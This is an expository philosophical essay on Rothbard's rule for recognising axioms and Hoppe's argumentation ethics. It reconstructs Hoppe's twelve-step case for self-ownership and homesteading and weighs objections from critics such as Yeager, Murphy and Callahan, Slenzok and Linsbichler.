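# Rothbard's and Hoppe's argument from undeniability: whether libertarian axioms are justified because no one can deny them without contradiction

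## What Rothbard and Hoppe claimed, and five questions for judging it

Argumentation ethics is a defence of libertarianism that the German philosopher and economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe developed in the mid-1980s. Hoppe holds that people own their bodies and any unowned things they were the first to use, and that nobody can argue against this without contradicting the act of arguing. Part of the idea came from the American economist Murray Rothbard, who thought that a claim has special standing when people have to use it even to deny it.

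Suppose Ann tells Ben that he does not own his body. Ben, who has read Hoppe, answers that she has contradicted herself. By arguing with him instead of using force, and letting him make up his own mind, he says, she treated his body as his to control, which is what she denied. Ann may feel caught but also suspect a trick. Did she grant Ben a right by letting him think and talk? If she did, does that show that he has one?

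Ben's answer follows Hoppe closely. In his lecture *On The Ethics of Argumentation*, Hoppe (2016) maintained that anyone who argues with another person instead of fighting already treats that person as separate and independent, with a body of his or her own. He took this to refute every form of ethical relativism and to show that private property is the only arrangement anyone can ultimately justify.

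Rothbard (1926–1995) wrote on economics, American history and political philosophy, and believed that all human rights were ultimately property rights, according to Reason's *Murray Rothbard* (2026). In economics he followed Ludwig von Mises, who tried to derive the whole subject from the claim that human beings act. Hoppe, born in 1949, took his doctorate in Frankfurt under Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who, with Karl-Otto Apel, looked for moral rules in the practice of argument. Habermas and Apel reached social democratic conclusions, while Hoppe, who moved to the United States in 1986 and worked beside Rothbard, reached libertarian ones.

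### The libertarian claims

Self-ownership is the claim that each person has the exclusive right to control his or her own body. Because the claim is about a right, a libertarian will say that a kidnapped woman still owns her body while her kidnapper controls her movements.

Homesteading, also called original appropriation, means acquiring an unowned thing by being the first to use it. Someone who clears and plants a field that nobody has ever worked becomes its owner, and after that, others can get it only by gift or exchange. Announcing a claim is not enough. In the chapters of *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) that Mises Daily reprinted as *A Crusoe Social Philosophy*, Rothbard imagined Robinson Crusoe landing on an empty continent and claiming all of it. He dismissed this as "sheer empty vainglory", since Crusoe owns only what he has worked.

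Under the non-aggression principle, no one may start using force against another person's body or justly acquired property. Rothbard called this an axiom in the second chapter of *For a New Liberty* (1973), which the Mises Institute has online as *Property and Exchange*, and he counted threats of force as force. He concluded from this axiom that taxation is robbery, conscription is slavery, and the state is the greatest aggressor.

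The principle is less basic than it looks, because the word "justly" presupposes an account of who owns what. Rothbard himself gave the case of a man who seizes a watch from someone else. The man may be a thief, or he may be the true owner taking his watch back, and nobody can tell which without knowing whose watch it was. Self-ownership and homesteading supply the account of ownership that the ban on aggression needs. Stephan Kinsella, a libertarian legal writer and steady defender of Hoppe, explains in *Defending Argumentation Ethics* (2002) why ownership matters so much to this school. Two people cannot put the same thing to different uses at the same time, he argues, and property rights settle in advance whose use prevails.

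Before he called these claims undeniable, Rothbard based them on human nature. In 1973 he argued that people have to learn, choose and act in order to live, and that violence cripples their ability to do so. He also argued by elimination. If people do not own themselves, either one class owns another or everybody owns an equal share of everybody else, and in the second case no one could do anything without the whole human race's permission. Richman (2014), in *Human Flourishing Requires Natural Rights and Non-Aggression*, points out that Rothbard at this stage treated non-aggression as something he had to derive, and did not say that denying it leads to a contradiction.

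In 1988, after reading Hoppe, Rothbard did make this claim. In *Breakthrough or Buncombe?*, Liberty's symposium on Hoppe's argument, he wrote that anyone who denies libertarian rights immediately contradicts themselves, and that Hoppe's case made his own "seem almost wimpy in comparison". On Mises Daily, Hoppe calls his defence of private property "essentially also Rothbard's". That is generous to Rothbard, because the strong claim, that arguing itself commits people to private property, is Hoppe's. Rothbard had supplied a rule for identifying axioms, and he later endorsed Hoppe's argument.

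### The debate in dates

The written debate spans almost seventy years. Rothbard published *In Defense of “Extreme Apriorism”* in the Southern Economic Journal in January 1957, and *The Ethics of Liberty* in 1982. Hoppe's article "The Ultimate Justification of the Private Property Ethic" appeared in Liberty magazine in September 1988, and ten commentators responded in the November issue, according to Kinsella (1994) in *The Undeniable Morality of Capitalism*. Robert Murphy and Gene Callahan published a critique in the Journal of Libertarian Studies in 2006, after posting a slightly different version online four years earlier. Frank van Dun, a Belgian legal theorist who had independently arrived at an argument much like Hoppe's, wrote a reply. Hoppe gave his lecture in 2016 to the Property and Freedom Society, which he had founded. The society published the collection *Rothbard at 100* (2026)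 on 2 March 2026, Rothbard's hundredth birthday. In it, *Thank You, Murray Rothbard, For Your Extreme “Defense of Extreme Apriorism”* (Polleit, 2026) still defends the 1957 article.

### Four distinctions

Knowledge is a priori when a person can have it by thinking alone. For example, nobody needs to survey families to know that an only child has no sisters. Hoppe follows Mises. In a book chapter, online as Mises Wire's *A Primer on Hoppe’s Argumentation Ethics*, Hoppe explains that, strictly speaking, people never see an action. They see bodies moving, and they understand the movement as action because they have reflected on what acting is. He claims the same a priori standing for private property. If he is right, no evidence about how property-owning or socialist societies have fared could count for or against his conclusion. People can still make mistakes in a priori reasoning, as they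 do in arithmetic.

Truth is also different from justification. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock when it happens to be right says something true without a good reason, while someone who trusts a reliable watch on the day it fails has a good reason but is mistaken. Hoppe accepts the distinction. "Argumentation does not make something true," he told his audience in 2016. He said that the earth goes round the sun whether or not anybody argues about it, and that arguing is how people justify a claim once somebody has raised it. This seems to limit what he can conclude, because "no one can justify any other ethic in argument" is a weaker statement than "the libertarian ethic is true". Yet in the Mises Wire text he also describes non-libertarian proposals as "falsified" by the act of proposing them, which sounds like a claim that they are untrue, so a reader has to keep checking whether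 he means truth or justification.

Hume's law, traced to David Hume (1711–1776), is the thesis that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. For example, "you ought to throw the milk out" does not follow from "the milk has gone sour" unless we add that people ought to throw out sour milk. Commentators disagreed about where Hoppe stood on this. Rothbard thought Hoppe had got beyond the gap between is and ought. Leland Yeager, an economist writing in the same issue of Liberty, thought Hoppe was trying to cross it and had failed. Hoppe says he never crosses it, because each step of his proof is a statement of fact about what people can and cannot justify. But then his conclusion is also a statement of fact, and getting from it to "you ought not to tax me" takes a further step. Hoppe would answer that arguing already commits people to certain norms, so the ought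 was there from the beginning. Much of the dispute is about whether arguing does commit people in this way.

The last distinction is between a precondition and a presupposition. A precondition is a fact that must hold for an act to take place. Nobody can sing without air, for example, whatever they believe about air. A presupposition is something a person must accept, or treat as accepted, in performing an act, whether or not it is true. A customer who haggles over a second-hand bicycle treats the seller as its owner, even if the bicycle is stolen.

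Some control over one's own body is plainly a precondition of arguing, but Hoppe claims that arguing presupposes ownership. When critics objected that slaves can argue with their masters, Hoppe agreed, and replied that he had never said libertarian rights must be in force before anyone can argue. In his view, a master cannot argue in earnest with a slave that slavery is justified and then keep him. Hoppe's earlier text is less careful, because he argues from a precondition there. He reasons that people with no right to control anything beyond their bodies would all cease to exist, leaving nobody to justify any norms. Even if arguing does presuppose ownership, Hoppe still has to prove that people have it. In the bicycle example, the customer has to deal with the seller as an owner, but that doesn't show whose bicycle it is.

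### Two claims and five questions

People who defend this style of argument tend to run two claims together:

(a) What no one can deny without contradiction is true.

(b) What no one can deny without contradiction is an axiom, that is, a starting point of reasoning.

An ordinary example helps to separate them. Nobody can deny in English that there are English sentences, because the denial would be one. The claim is also true, but it is true because there are people who speak English, and two thousand years ago it was false. Someone who denied it today in French would be wrong without contradicting himself. So the contradiction shows that the claim holds whenever an English speaker tries to deny it, but does little to explain why. As for (b), hardly anyone would build a theory on the existence of English sentences, a minor fact that people know because they know many others. The two claims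 can also separate in the opposite direction, since a mathematician may adopt an axiom to see what follows from it and never hold that it is true of anything.

In 1988 Rothbard praised Hoppe for deducing an ethic of rights from self-evident axioms. He also ranked that ethic with Mises's claim that human beings act, as something nobody can deny without using it. But a conclusion deduced from axioms is a theorem, so it could be perfectly secure and still not be where the reasoning starts.

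With the two claims apart, the argument comes down to five questions.

1. What kind of contradiction does the denier commit? Ann's sentence might clash with itself, as "this triangle has four sides" does. Or it might be quite consistent as a sentence and clash only with something she does in uttering it.

2. Does truth follow? If Ann cannot consistently tell Ben that he does not own his body, the reason may be that he does own it. It may also be that she is badly placed to say otherwise, in which case somebody who kept quiet could believe it without any trouble.

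3. Does the status of an axiom follow? Ben's ownership of his body might be true, and awkward to deny, and still rest on deeper claims about human nature or human welfare. Rothbard himself thought in 1973 that it rested on human nature.

4. Does arguing presuppose a right? Ann needs Ben to be able to listen and answer. She can have that by leaving him alone for the time being, and it is not obvious that she must also think that she would wrong him if she stopped.

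5. How far would the right reach? It might last only as long as the conversation, or it might cover Ben's body and not his farm. Hoppe claims all of it: the whole body, everything that each party had rightfully acquired before they began to argue, and a right that holds after they stop.

None of these questions is about whether a libertarian society would be good to live in. Yeager, who called Hoppe's case "a tissue of bald assertions", said in the same piece that he agreed with him about the desirability of capitalism and a broadly libertarian view of personal rights. The questions also differ in importance. Hoppe could be wrong on the third and keep his politics, since a derived right binds people as much as an axiomatic one. But if he is wrong on the fourth, there is no right over the body for him to extend to the farm.

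## Rothbard's rule for recognising an axiom

Rothbard had a test for axioms long before he read Hoppe. In *The Mantle of Science* (1960), an essay against using the methods of physics to study people, he wrote that a man who cannot affirm a proposition without using its negation contradicts himself, and is also "conceding to the negation the status of an axiom". In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), he wrote that a proposition becomes an axiom when the person who denies it is "using it in the very course of the supposed refutation". The two versions are equivalent. If I must be conscious to assert that nobody is conscious, then "somebody is conscious" is an axiom.

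Consciousness was one of Rothbard's own examples, and probably the one where his rule seems most plausible. But "using" a claim can mean reasoning from it, being an example of it, or behaving as if one believed it. He never chose between these meanings, and his applications of the rule shift from one to another.

### The boomerang

Rothbard took the idea from R. P. Phillips, whose 1930s textbook, *Modern Thomistic Philosophy*, taught the philosophy of Thomas Aquinas. In a footnote, Rothbard reported that Phillips called this feature of an axiom a "boomerang principle", because we throw the axiom away and it comes back. But Phillips used the name only for the principle of contradiction, according to which being and not-being are opposites. He argued that if somebody denies this and declares that being is not-being, the two terms become interchangeable. We may then replace "not-being" with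 "being" in the denier's own sentence, which turns it into "being is being", the claim the denier wanted to avoid.

In Phillips's example, the denial defeats itself because of what the sentence means, whether or not anyone asserts it, whereas Rothbard's cases all depend on somebody doing the denying. Phillips also concluded only that the principle is unassailable as a mental fact. He then asked separately whether the objects we think about have any reality outside the mind. Rothbard turned a remark about one law of logic into the general mark of an axiom, and applied it to claims about human beings.

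### The action axiom

The action axiom is Mises's claim that human beings act, that is, use means to reach ends. He called the science he built on it praxeology. Rothbard's argument that nobody can deny its starting point, which he repeated in Liberty in 1988, goes like this:

1. To deny something is to act, since the denier uses words as a means to an end.
2. So anyone who denies that human beings act is acting.
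3. So the denier uses the claim in the course of denying it.
4. A claim that people have to use in order to deny it is an axiom.
5. So it is an axiom that human beings act.

"Human beings act" can mean that some people act or that all do. A man who sings the words "some people never sing" may well be right, but if he sang "nobody ever sings", his singing would contradict his words. Similarly, if Ann denies that human beings act, her denial is a counterexample to "nobody ever acts". But it doesn't refute "some people never act", which is all she needs to deny that everyone acts.

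Rothbard moved between the two readings. In *In Defense of "Extreme Apriorism"* he described the axiom as "the existence of human action", and a little further on as true of all human beings, everywhere and at any time. In 1988 he glossed it as "that everyone acts". Hoppe's introduction to the 1998 edition of *The Ethics of Liberty* makes a stronger claim, that people "always and invariably pursue their most highly valued ends". Rothbard did not think everything people do is purposeful. In a 1976 essay, online as *Rothbard on Praxeology*, he contrasted action with reflexes such as the knee-jerk. But even the modest claim that every person sometimes acts goes well beyond what a denial can establish, which is that one person acted once. Economics needs the claim about every person, because a theory of prices is about buyers and sellers, and hardly any of them have ever denied that they act.

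Linsbichler (2024), in *What Rothbard could have done but did not do*, granted for the sake of argument that Rothbard knew by looking inward that he himself had goals. To conclude that other people have goals too, Rothbard would have to reason by analogy, which is a kind of induction, and he held that the science of human action neither needs induction nor has room for it. Linsbichler also points out that behaviourists describe what people do without attributing purposes to them, so it is at least conceivable that the axiom is false. I find the first point harder to answer than the second. A theory can leave purposes out even if people have them, and a behaviourist who denies his own purposes does run into Rothbard's rule. But the rule doesn't stop him from denying that other people have purposes.

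The blogger momcilon also objects to premise 1. *Against Praxeology* argues that a denial might be reflexive or unconscious, as thoughts under the influence of drugs can be, so Rothbard's defenders must first show that the denier was in the right state of mind. This objection is weak by itself, because a sleeper who mutters "nobody acts" has not denied anything. But it does show that "deny" already means a purposeful act. A thorough behaviourist will admit that he makes the sounds but dispute that he makes them on purpose. Rothbard then has to appeal to introspection, and in 1960 he did argue that each person knows by introspection that he chooses. But then the axiom rests on introspection, and the rule adds little.

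The best reply to the problem of "some" and "all" is Aristotelian. Rasmussen (2020), in *Rothbard’s Account of the Axiom of Human Action*, offers what he calls a neo-Aristotelian-Thomistic defence, and Anthony Flood, a sympathetic expositor of Rothbard, set out similar reasoning in 2008. On Flood's account, "human beings act" describes what a human being is. We learn it by applying reason to the human beings we observe, starting with ourselves, much as a student who understands why the angles of one triangle add up to 180 degrees need not measure the others. *On Praxeology and the Question of Aristotelian Apriorism* argues that living beings must keep acting to stay alive, which gives a reason to expect that all humans act.

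If this works, it justifies "all". It also makes the argument depend on our ability to recognise a nature in a single instance, rather than on the contradiction in denying the axiom, and Linsbichler objects that Rothbard never explained how to tell such an insight from a strong conviction. Another problem is that the property Flood names is a capacity to act, which a person keeps while asleep, whereas an economist needs people to be exercising that capacity when they buy and sell.

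Lopez and Esfeld (2025) defend Rothbard's method by a different route. They argue that no empirical method can pick out actions, and that we identify them only by taking a normative stance, roughly, treating what people do as something they can have reasons for. This fits conversation well, since Ann hears Ben's answers as reasons, not noises. It may explain why she never asks for proof that everyone acts, but it doesn't prove that everyone does.

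### A law of thought or a law of reality

Rothbard and Mises both accepted the axiom but disagreed about what kind of truth it was. Rothbard explained in 1957 that Mises, following Kant, considered it a law of thought, which the mind brings to experience rather than learns from it. (This is one reading of Mises. *The Vacuity of Ludwig von Mises’s Apriorism* points out that commentators have drawn many incompatible positions from his writings.) Rothbard followed Aristotle and Aquinas and called the axiom a law of reality. He held that people really do act, and that we learn this by reflecting on our own experience.

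Rothbard admitted that this made the axiom "empirical" in a sense, but he thought that sense so far from what modern empiricists meant that he might as well go on calling the axiom "a priori". He held that nothing could conceivably falsify it, that the evidence for it is inner, and that historians need it before they can make sense of any events. It mattered to him that the axiom was true of the world, because he thought false assumptions, though often useful in physics, "wreak havoc" in economics. Fritz Machlup, once a student of Mises, had offered an easier defence. According to the Mises Institute, he held that some assumptions, true or not, are immune from testing because we need them to test anything else.

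The disagreement matters for the rule because, if the axiom is only a law of thought, the denier's failure shows how people have to think but leaves open Phillips's further question about the world outside the mind. Rothbard's version answers that question, but in 1957 he relied on the claim that some propositions become evident as soon as somebody states them, not on the boomerang.

### Free will

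Determinism is the view that earlier causes settle everything that happens, including what each of us believes. Rothbard's 1960 essay contains this argument against it:

1. If determinism is true, causes settle what everyone believes, including the determinist.
2. If causes settle what people believe, nobody is free to weigh an argument and reach a conclusion.
3. A determinist who argues is asking listeners to weigh an argument and reach a conclusion.
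4. So the determinist relies on the free will that determinism denies.
5. So, by the rule, free will is an axiom.

Premise 2 is the weak point. When you look out of the window and see rain, the rain causes you to believe that it is raining, and that is what makes the belief worth having. If you were free to believe in sunshine whatever you saw, you would be a worse judge of the weather. A determinist can likewise think of arguments as causes that change the minds of people who understand them. He needs listeners who respond to reasons, and he can hold that earlier causes made them respond.

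In 1982 Rothbard put the point more carefully, with a reference to Kant. He wrote that nobody can coherently believe both that he is making a judgment and that a "foreign cause" is determining him to make it. This is persuasive if the cause bypasses the person's reasoning. Someone who learns that a hypnotist planted a belief in him, for example, has lost his grounds for it. But the argument does not cover causes that work through his reasoning, such as a good proof. Rothbard thought there was no middle ground, because a man's actions have one ultimate ruler, either his own free will or some cause outside it. He supported this with the law of the excluded middle. But that law implies only that a choice is either free or not free. It leaves open whether a choice with causes can be free, and determinists and their opponents have always disagreed about that.

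So someone who doubts consciousness shows by doubting that he is conscious, but a determinist does not show by arguing that he has free will. At most he treats his listeners as free, and he can explain even that in determinist terms.

### The value of life

Rothbard's boldest use of the rule is in the Crusoe chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*. Crusoe is about to eat some mushrooms when another castaway shouts that they are poisonous, and he switches to berries. Both men take it for granted that poison is bad because life and health are good. Rothbard added that if Crusoe had known about the poison and eaten the mushrooms anyway, perhaps for "kicks", his choice would have been objectively immoral. But why should life be an objective value? He answered with the rule:

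1. Anyone who takes part in a discussion, including one about values, is alive.
2. Anyone who stays alive and takes part is affirming life, since a real opponent of life would have no business doing either.
3. So the opponent of life affirms it in the course of the discussion.
4. So the preservation and furtherance of one's life is an incontestable axiom.

Premise 1 is true, but premise 2 is false. A guest who complains that a party is dreadful may still be there because he is waiting for a lift, and people go on living out of habit, fear of dying, or concern for their children. Arguing requires being alive, but meeting a precondition is not the same as endorsing it. Leland Yeager's example against Hoppe in *Liberty* fits here even better. A fatally ill man with no hope of arguing much longer may enjoy arguing well in the time he has left. He could use that time to argue that long life is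 overrated.

Suppose, though, that everyone who argues does value being alive. That would be a fact about their preferences. When Ann denies that anybody acts, her denial is itself an action, so it makes "somebody acts" true. But valuing her life does not make it valuable, any more than liking a painting makes it good. The conclusion also concerns furthering life as well as having it, and people can argue without believing that life should be furthered. Nor does the rule apply to Crusoe, the man it was meant for, since he can eat the poisonous mushrooms in silence without joining a discussion or contradicting anything.

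A defender could say that Rothbard was relying on a larger picture. For an Aristotelian, all of a living thing's activities are for the sake of its life. Arguing is one of those activities, so a man who argues against life uses the activity against its own purpose. This position is serious, and it explains why Rothbard thought the conclusion covered flourishing as well as survival. But accepting it requires believing that living things have purposes by nature and that we can learn what is good from those purposes, and the argument from joining a discussion cannot persuade anyone who doesn't already believe this.

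### Self-ownership without the rule

Rothbard could have used this rule in the same book to argue that people exercise self-ownership when they deny it, but he returned to his argument by elimination. He wrote that ownership of one group by another is an ethic that does not apply to all human beings alike, and compared it to a natural right of the Hohenzollerns, the Prussian royal family, to rule everybody else. Giving everyone an equal share in everyone would apply to all alike, but nobody can keep watch over the whole human race, so a few people would end up doing the supervising and become the owners. If the scheme did work as intended, humanity would die out because nobody could act without first getting permission.

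George Mavrodes, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, pointed out that Rothbard had overlooked the possibility that no one owns anyone, including himself. Rothbard replied in a footnote that ownership "signifies range of control", so without it no one could do anything. This reply confuses control with the right to control. People without control of their bodies would be helpless, but Mavrodes was talking about people without the right to control them. Edward Feser, another philosopher, objected in 2006 that animals control things and survive without owning anything.

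*Feser on Rothbard as a Philosopher*, a reply in the journal Libertarian Papers, tries to defend the footnote by reading it as a definition. To own your body is to be able to control it free of coercive interference, so anyone who lacks ownership cannot act. On that definition, however, a kidnapped woman stops owning herself once she is locked up, which no libertarian wants to say. The reply also notes that Rothbard had called self-ownership a "basic axiom" in 1973, and treats his elimination of the alternatives as an indirect proof like Aristotle's for the principle of contradiction. But Aristotle needed his opponent only to say something meaningful, and Rothbard's opponent can do that while recommending a partial ethic or one that would end in disaster.

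Rothbard needed a reason to care about the disaster, so he appealed to what is best for man and his life on earth. The rule therefore supports his case for self-ownership only indirectly, through the value of life, which is where the rule is weakest. The rest of the case is about human nature. Crusoe finds by introspection that his mind commands his body, and Rothbard called this a "natural ownership over his self". As in 1973, he added that aggression goes against the way people have to live. A reader can accept all this as description and still ask why nobody may interfere with it.

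### "Hans Hoppe has proven me wrong"

Rothbard knew that this was an ethical argument and that economics could not replace it. In 1988 he wrote in *Liberty* that he had been telling economists for more than thirty years that they could not reach policy conclusions from value-free economics alone and had to bring in an ethical system. He had defended Mises on the same ground in 1957, arguing that Mises showed as an economist that free markets lead to abundance, and chose them as a citizen who wanted abundance.

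"Hans Hoppe has proven me wrong," Rothbard wrote, because Hoppe had started from axioms such as the action axiom and arrived at a full ethic of property rights without a state. Rothbard repeated his 1960 rule almost word for word, including the footnote about the boomerang, and now applied it to libertarian rights. He thought Hoppe's argument improved on earlier attempts to draw ethics from discussion, such as van Dun's, because those left people free to ask why they should want to keep a discussion going, whereas Hoppe's was supposed to hold for any argument, including one against libertarian rights. Rothbard saw no conflict with his own natural-rights theory, and suggested investigating how much of the rest of ethics axioms of this kind could establish.

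For self-ownership to be an axiom by Rothbard's rule, a person who denies it must use it in the denial. Using a mouth and a brain is not enough, because self-ownership is a right to them, and a person could use them without having that right. Rothbard asserted that every argument implies this right for both speaker and listener, but left it to Hoppe to show how.

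## Hoppe's argument, step by step

Hoppe tried to show that libertarian axioms are undeniable by asking what people already accept when they argue with one another. The method came from Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. Suppose Ann says to Ben, "Let me convince you with reasons, but you may not object to any of them." She undermines her own offer, because convincing somebody with reasons includes hearing their objections. Apel and Habermas thought that anyone who argues in earnest relies on a set of norms like this one, even if they have never thought about those norms or are arguing against them.

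Habermas worked with a list of such norms. Everyone who can speak and act may take part, question any assertion, introduce new ones, and express attitudes, wishes and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. He connected these rules with the idea that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in such a discussion, and he left it to these discussions to settle what the norms should be. He therefore did not derive property rights from the rules of discourse, and he held that people have to argue about property as they do about everything else.

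Habermas also thought his list might be wrong, and in *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983) he treated its entries as conjectures about what arguers rely on. When a critic rejects an entry, its defender tries to show that the critic's own argument relies on it, and if the defender fails, the list has to change. Apel more ambitiously claimed to have found an ultimate foundation for ethics, and Hoppe sided with him. In his 2016 lecture, Hoppe named Apel as a more important source than Habermas, his own teacher. Slenzok (2022), in *The Libertarian Argumentation Ethics, the Transcendental Pragmatics of Language*, agrees, and dates the first version of Hoppe's argument to a 1987 German book, *Eigentum, Anarchie und Staat* ("Property, Anarchy and the State").

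Hoppe drew on Mises to add to the norms of Apel and Habermas. Arguing is an action, actions need means, and means are scarce, so even people who only want to talk have to settle who controls what. Murphy and Callahan (2006), in *Hans-Hermann Hoppe's Argumentation Ethic*, list the norms he added as exclusive control over one's own body, a right to homestead ownerless things, and a right to exchange them voluntarily. Mises would not have agreed with Hoppe, because he believed that economics could tell people whether their means suited their ends, but that no science could tell them which ends were just.

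Frank van Dun wrote his version independently, in Dutch, and he and Hoppe learned of each other's work only years later. Hoppe borrowed one of van Dun's examples for the lecture, Hume's remark that reason is and ought to be the slave of the passions. Van Dun answers that Hume does the opposite of what he recommends, because he gives reasons for his claim and takes reasons seriously.

### The twelve steps

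Hoppe put his argument into seven statements in the lecture, and steps 1 to 7 restate them in order. Steps 8 to 12 restate what he then said about how people come to own things.

1. People raise, justify and settle every claim that something is true in the course of argument.
2. Nobody can dispute step 1 without arguing.
3. Arguing is an action. People who argue use their bodies, and other things, to reach agreement about whether a claim is true.
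4. Arguing is free of conflict. The parties disagree about something, but they have chosen to settle it peacefully.
5. Some norms make arguing possible, and nobody can dispute those norms in argument without a performative contradiction.
6. Arguing is possible only if each party has a right to exclusive control of (a) his or her own body and (b) whatever he or she had acquired before the argument began and independently of the other party.
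7. So nobody can argue, without a performative contradiction, that either party lacks these rights.
8. People who argue about a conflict want a peaceful solution to it and to all future conflicts.
9. They can have this if every scarce thing always has a private owner whom everybody can identify, and in no other way.
10. Only the first user of a thing can take it without conflict. Anyone who comes later needs the first user's consent.
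11. So a rule that gives latecomers a claim would produce endless conflict, and nobody can argue for it without a performative contradiction.
12. So nobody can justify in argument any principle of property other than self-ownership, homesteading and voluntary transfer.

Steps 7, 11 and 12 are conclusions, and the others are premises.

### Why Hoppe starts from argument

Hoppe calls the thought in steps 1 and 2 the a priori of argumentation. He defends it in *A Theory of Socialism and Capitalism* (Hoppe 1989) on the grounds that "one cannot communicate and argue that one cannot communicate and argue". The point of step 1 is that claims need justifying only when somebody makes them, and that we justify a claim by giving reasons for it. Nobody owes a stone or a fish a justification, because they make no claims.

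By 2016 Hoppe thought that every philosopher who had looked for a starting point had started from argument without noticing. Descartes began with "I think, therefore I am", but that is a proposition and he argued for it. Mises began with action, and argued that nobody can purposefully refrain from acting. Karl Popper denied that philosophy has any ultimate starting point, and claimed that his denial was true. Hoppe accepts that arguing is only one kind of action, and a fairly rare one. But he thinks we have to argue to say so, and that argument therefore comes first in the order of knowledge.

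This is also why he rejected the nearest rival theory, the American philosopher Alan Gewirth's attempt to derive rights from action. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts must value certain goods, such as the freedom to act. Hoppe replied in 1989 that my having to value something does not mean that you must respect it as mine by right. In his view, the idea of a claim that holds for everyone appears only when people start to argue. He chose argument over human nature for a similar reason, because even sympathetic readers of the natural-rights tradition had complained that human nature was too vague to yield definite rules.

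Followers of Popper object that a deduction is only as good as its premises, which need justifying in turn, and so on without end. Hoppe answers that he is offering a transcendental argument, which points out something that doubters accept merely by arguing for their doubts. Douglas Rasmussen, one of the commentators in Liberty, explained that such an argument must start from an unavoidable activity and establish something necessary for that activity. For Hoppe, this means that arguing must be unavoidable and that it must be impossible without libertarian rights.

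Rasmussen doubted the first, since many people never try to justify their beliefs. Hoppe has never denied that people can refuse to argue. In 2016 he said that no one owes such a person an argument in return. He added that others would have to treat someone who always refused as something to tame or train, like an animal or a small child who screams "no" at everything.

Slenzok finds a gap between steps 1 and 2. Someone could say that he has to argue for this particular claim but that nobody has to argue for some others. He would be denying step 1 without contradicting himself. So even though nobody can argue against step 1 without arguing, it doesn't follow that every truth claim depends on argument. Slenzok thinks that Apel can fill the gap with his consensus theory of truth, on which "true" means what ideal arguers would come to agree on, and that Hoppe's defenders have to accept this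 theory to keep the argument. Whether anything true follows from Hoppe's proof therefore depends a great deal on how we read step 1.

### A peaceful use of the body

Step 3 concerns the body. When Ann tells Ben that he does not own himself, she uses her lungs and tongue, and he uses his ears. Bodies are scarce in the economist's sense, meaning two people can want to use the same one for different purposes. Slenzok retells a story from Hoppe's other writings in which Robinson Crusoe and Friday live in the Garden of Eden. They have plenty of everything except their own bodies and room to stand, so they can still collide if both want the same spot. Hoppe concludes that any complete ethic must specify who may control which scarce things, and so must be a theory of property.

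Hoppe's account of step 4 changed over the years. In 1989 he meant that arguers can always at least agree that they disagree. Ben can disagree only if he is free to say "no", and Hoppe took this to mean that both parties recognise each other's exclusive control over their bodies. In 2016 he made the stronger claim that people who argue about a conflict have agreed not to fight and are willing to respect the result. He thinks a man contradicts the purpose of what he is doing if he proposes to argue about whose will is to prevail but announces that he will fight afterwards whatever the outcome. He thinks the same of a judge who holds a trial to find out which of two men is in the right but plans to ignore the finding.

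In the lecture he also distinguishes, for the first time, between disagreement and conflict. People disagree, in his sense, when they hold different beliefs about a fact, and they are in conflict when they want to use the same thing in incompatible ways. If Ann and Ben disagree about the height of a building, they need a yardstick, and Ann would contradict the purpose of the argument if she kept it from him. Everyone must have access to the tools that would settle the question, and the parties set aside any quarrels about property until they have finished. But if they are arguing about whose yardstick it is, Ann can refuse to hand it over without contradicting herself, though her refusal may still be unjustified.

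People may have to share things to achieve the purpose of an argument about facts, but this doesn't change who owns them. Hoppe draws his conclusions about ownership from arguments about conflicts, where the parties are trying to settle who may use what.

### From arguing to a right

Step 5 stays close to Apel and Habermas, and Hoppe's own claim begins with step 6. His reason for 6(a) is that arguers have to be independent. If Ann got Ben to nod by threatening or paying him, she couldn't tell from his nod whether her reasons were good. In the lecture Hoppe ruled out threats and bribes for this reason, and said that each party must be able to reach the conclusion "on his own, i.e., autonomously". He contrasts this with heteronomy, or being under somebody else's direction. Hoppe says that a person who denies Ben's right to his body affirms heteronomy while taking part in an activity that depends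 on autonomy.

Hoppe gives the same reason for 6(b). Suppose Ann could take Ben's house whenever he disagreed with her. Ben could still speak, but he would hardly be free to judge her arguments on their merits. Hoppe concludes that autonomy also requires each party to have a right to his or her prior possessions.

In these steps Hoppe moves from what arguers need to what they have a right to. In the Mises Wire version of his 1988 article, he wrote that anyone who tries to justify any norm has to presuppose an exclusive right of control over his body "simply in order to say, 'I propose such and such.'" Several commentators in Liberty immediately objected that speaking requires control of our bodies, which is different from a right to control them. The fourth of the five questions, whether arguing presupposes a right, concerns step 6.

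The 1989 book adds a step here that is not among the lecture's seven statements. Hoppe noted that anyone who argues for a norm offers it to everyone who can understand the argument, so the norm must be universalizable, meaning it must apply to everyone in the same way. He thought this requirement alone ruled out most existing kinds of socialism, because they depend on rules under which, for example, some people owe taxes and others are entitled to spend them. He allowed rules that treat people differently if all of them could accept the distinction as grounded in the nature of things.

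But Hoppe saw that the test is too weak to select one set of norms. "Everybody must get drunk on Sundays or be fined" passes it, and so does a rule that punishes anyone who drinks. Even "everybody has the right to uninvitedly aggress against other people" passes. To reject this last rule, he again appealed to the use of one's body in argument. Someone who defends the rule in argument asks listeners to judge it freely, and Hoppe argued that this presupposes that nobody may attack the listeners while they do.

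Step 7 combines steps 5 and 6. Hoppe is not always consistent about where the contradiction lies. In 1988 he said that people who deny the right have accepted it by speaking, which means that Ann relies on what she denies. In 2016 he also said that denying it is "contrary to the very purpose of argumentation", which means that Ann recommends something that would frustrate her aim in talking to Ben. One of these accounts could be right even if the other is wrong.

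### From the body to the field

Suppose Hoppe has established step 7, so that Ben's body is his, and so is whatever he already had when Ann began to argue with him. This does not tell us how Ben could have come to own a field, or what to do if he and Ann both claim it. In the lecture, Hoppe answers by looking at what people who argue about a conflict are trying to achieve.

In step 8, Hoppe says that the people arguing want peace with one another in general, not only in the matter at hand. They want rules that would let people live without conflict "from the beginning of mankind until its end". According to step 9, private ownership provides this. If everyone uses only their own things, and everyone can see whose things are whose, people will never clash, however much their plans differ. Hoppe first says that this is enough to avoid conflict, and soon afterwards that "only one solution exists".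 He needs this second, stronger claim to exclude every other system.

Slenzok points out that joint ownership, as in kibbutzim, squats and marriages, can work while everyone involved wants the same thing. He thinks this doesn't affect Hoppe's argument, which is about what to do when people want different things. Hoppe also accepts that partnerships and associations can own things, as long as their members joined voluntarily.

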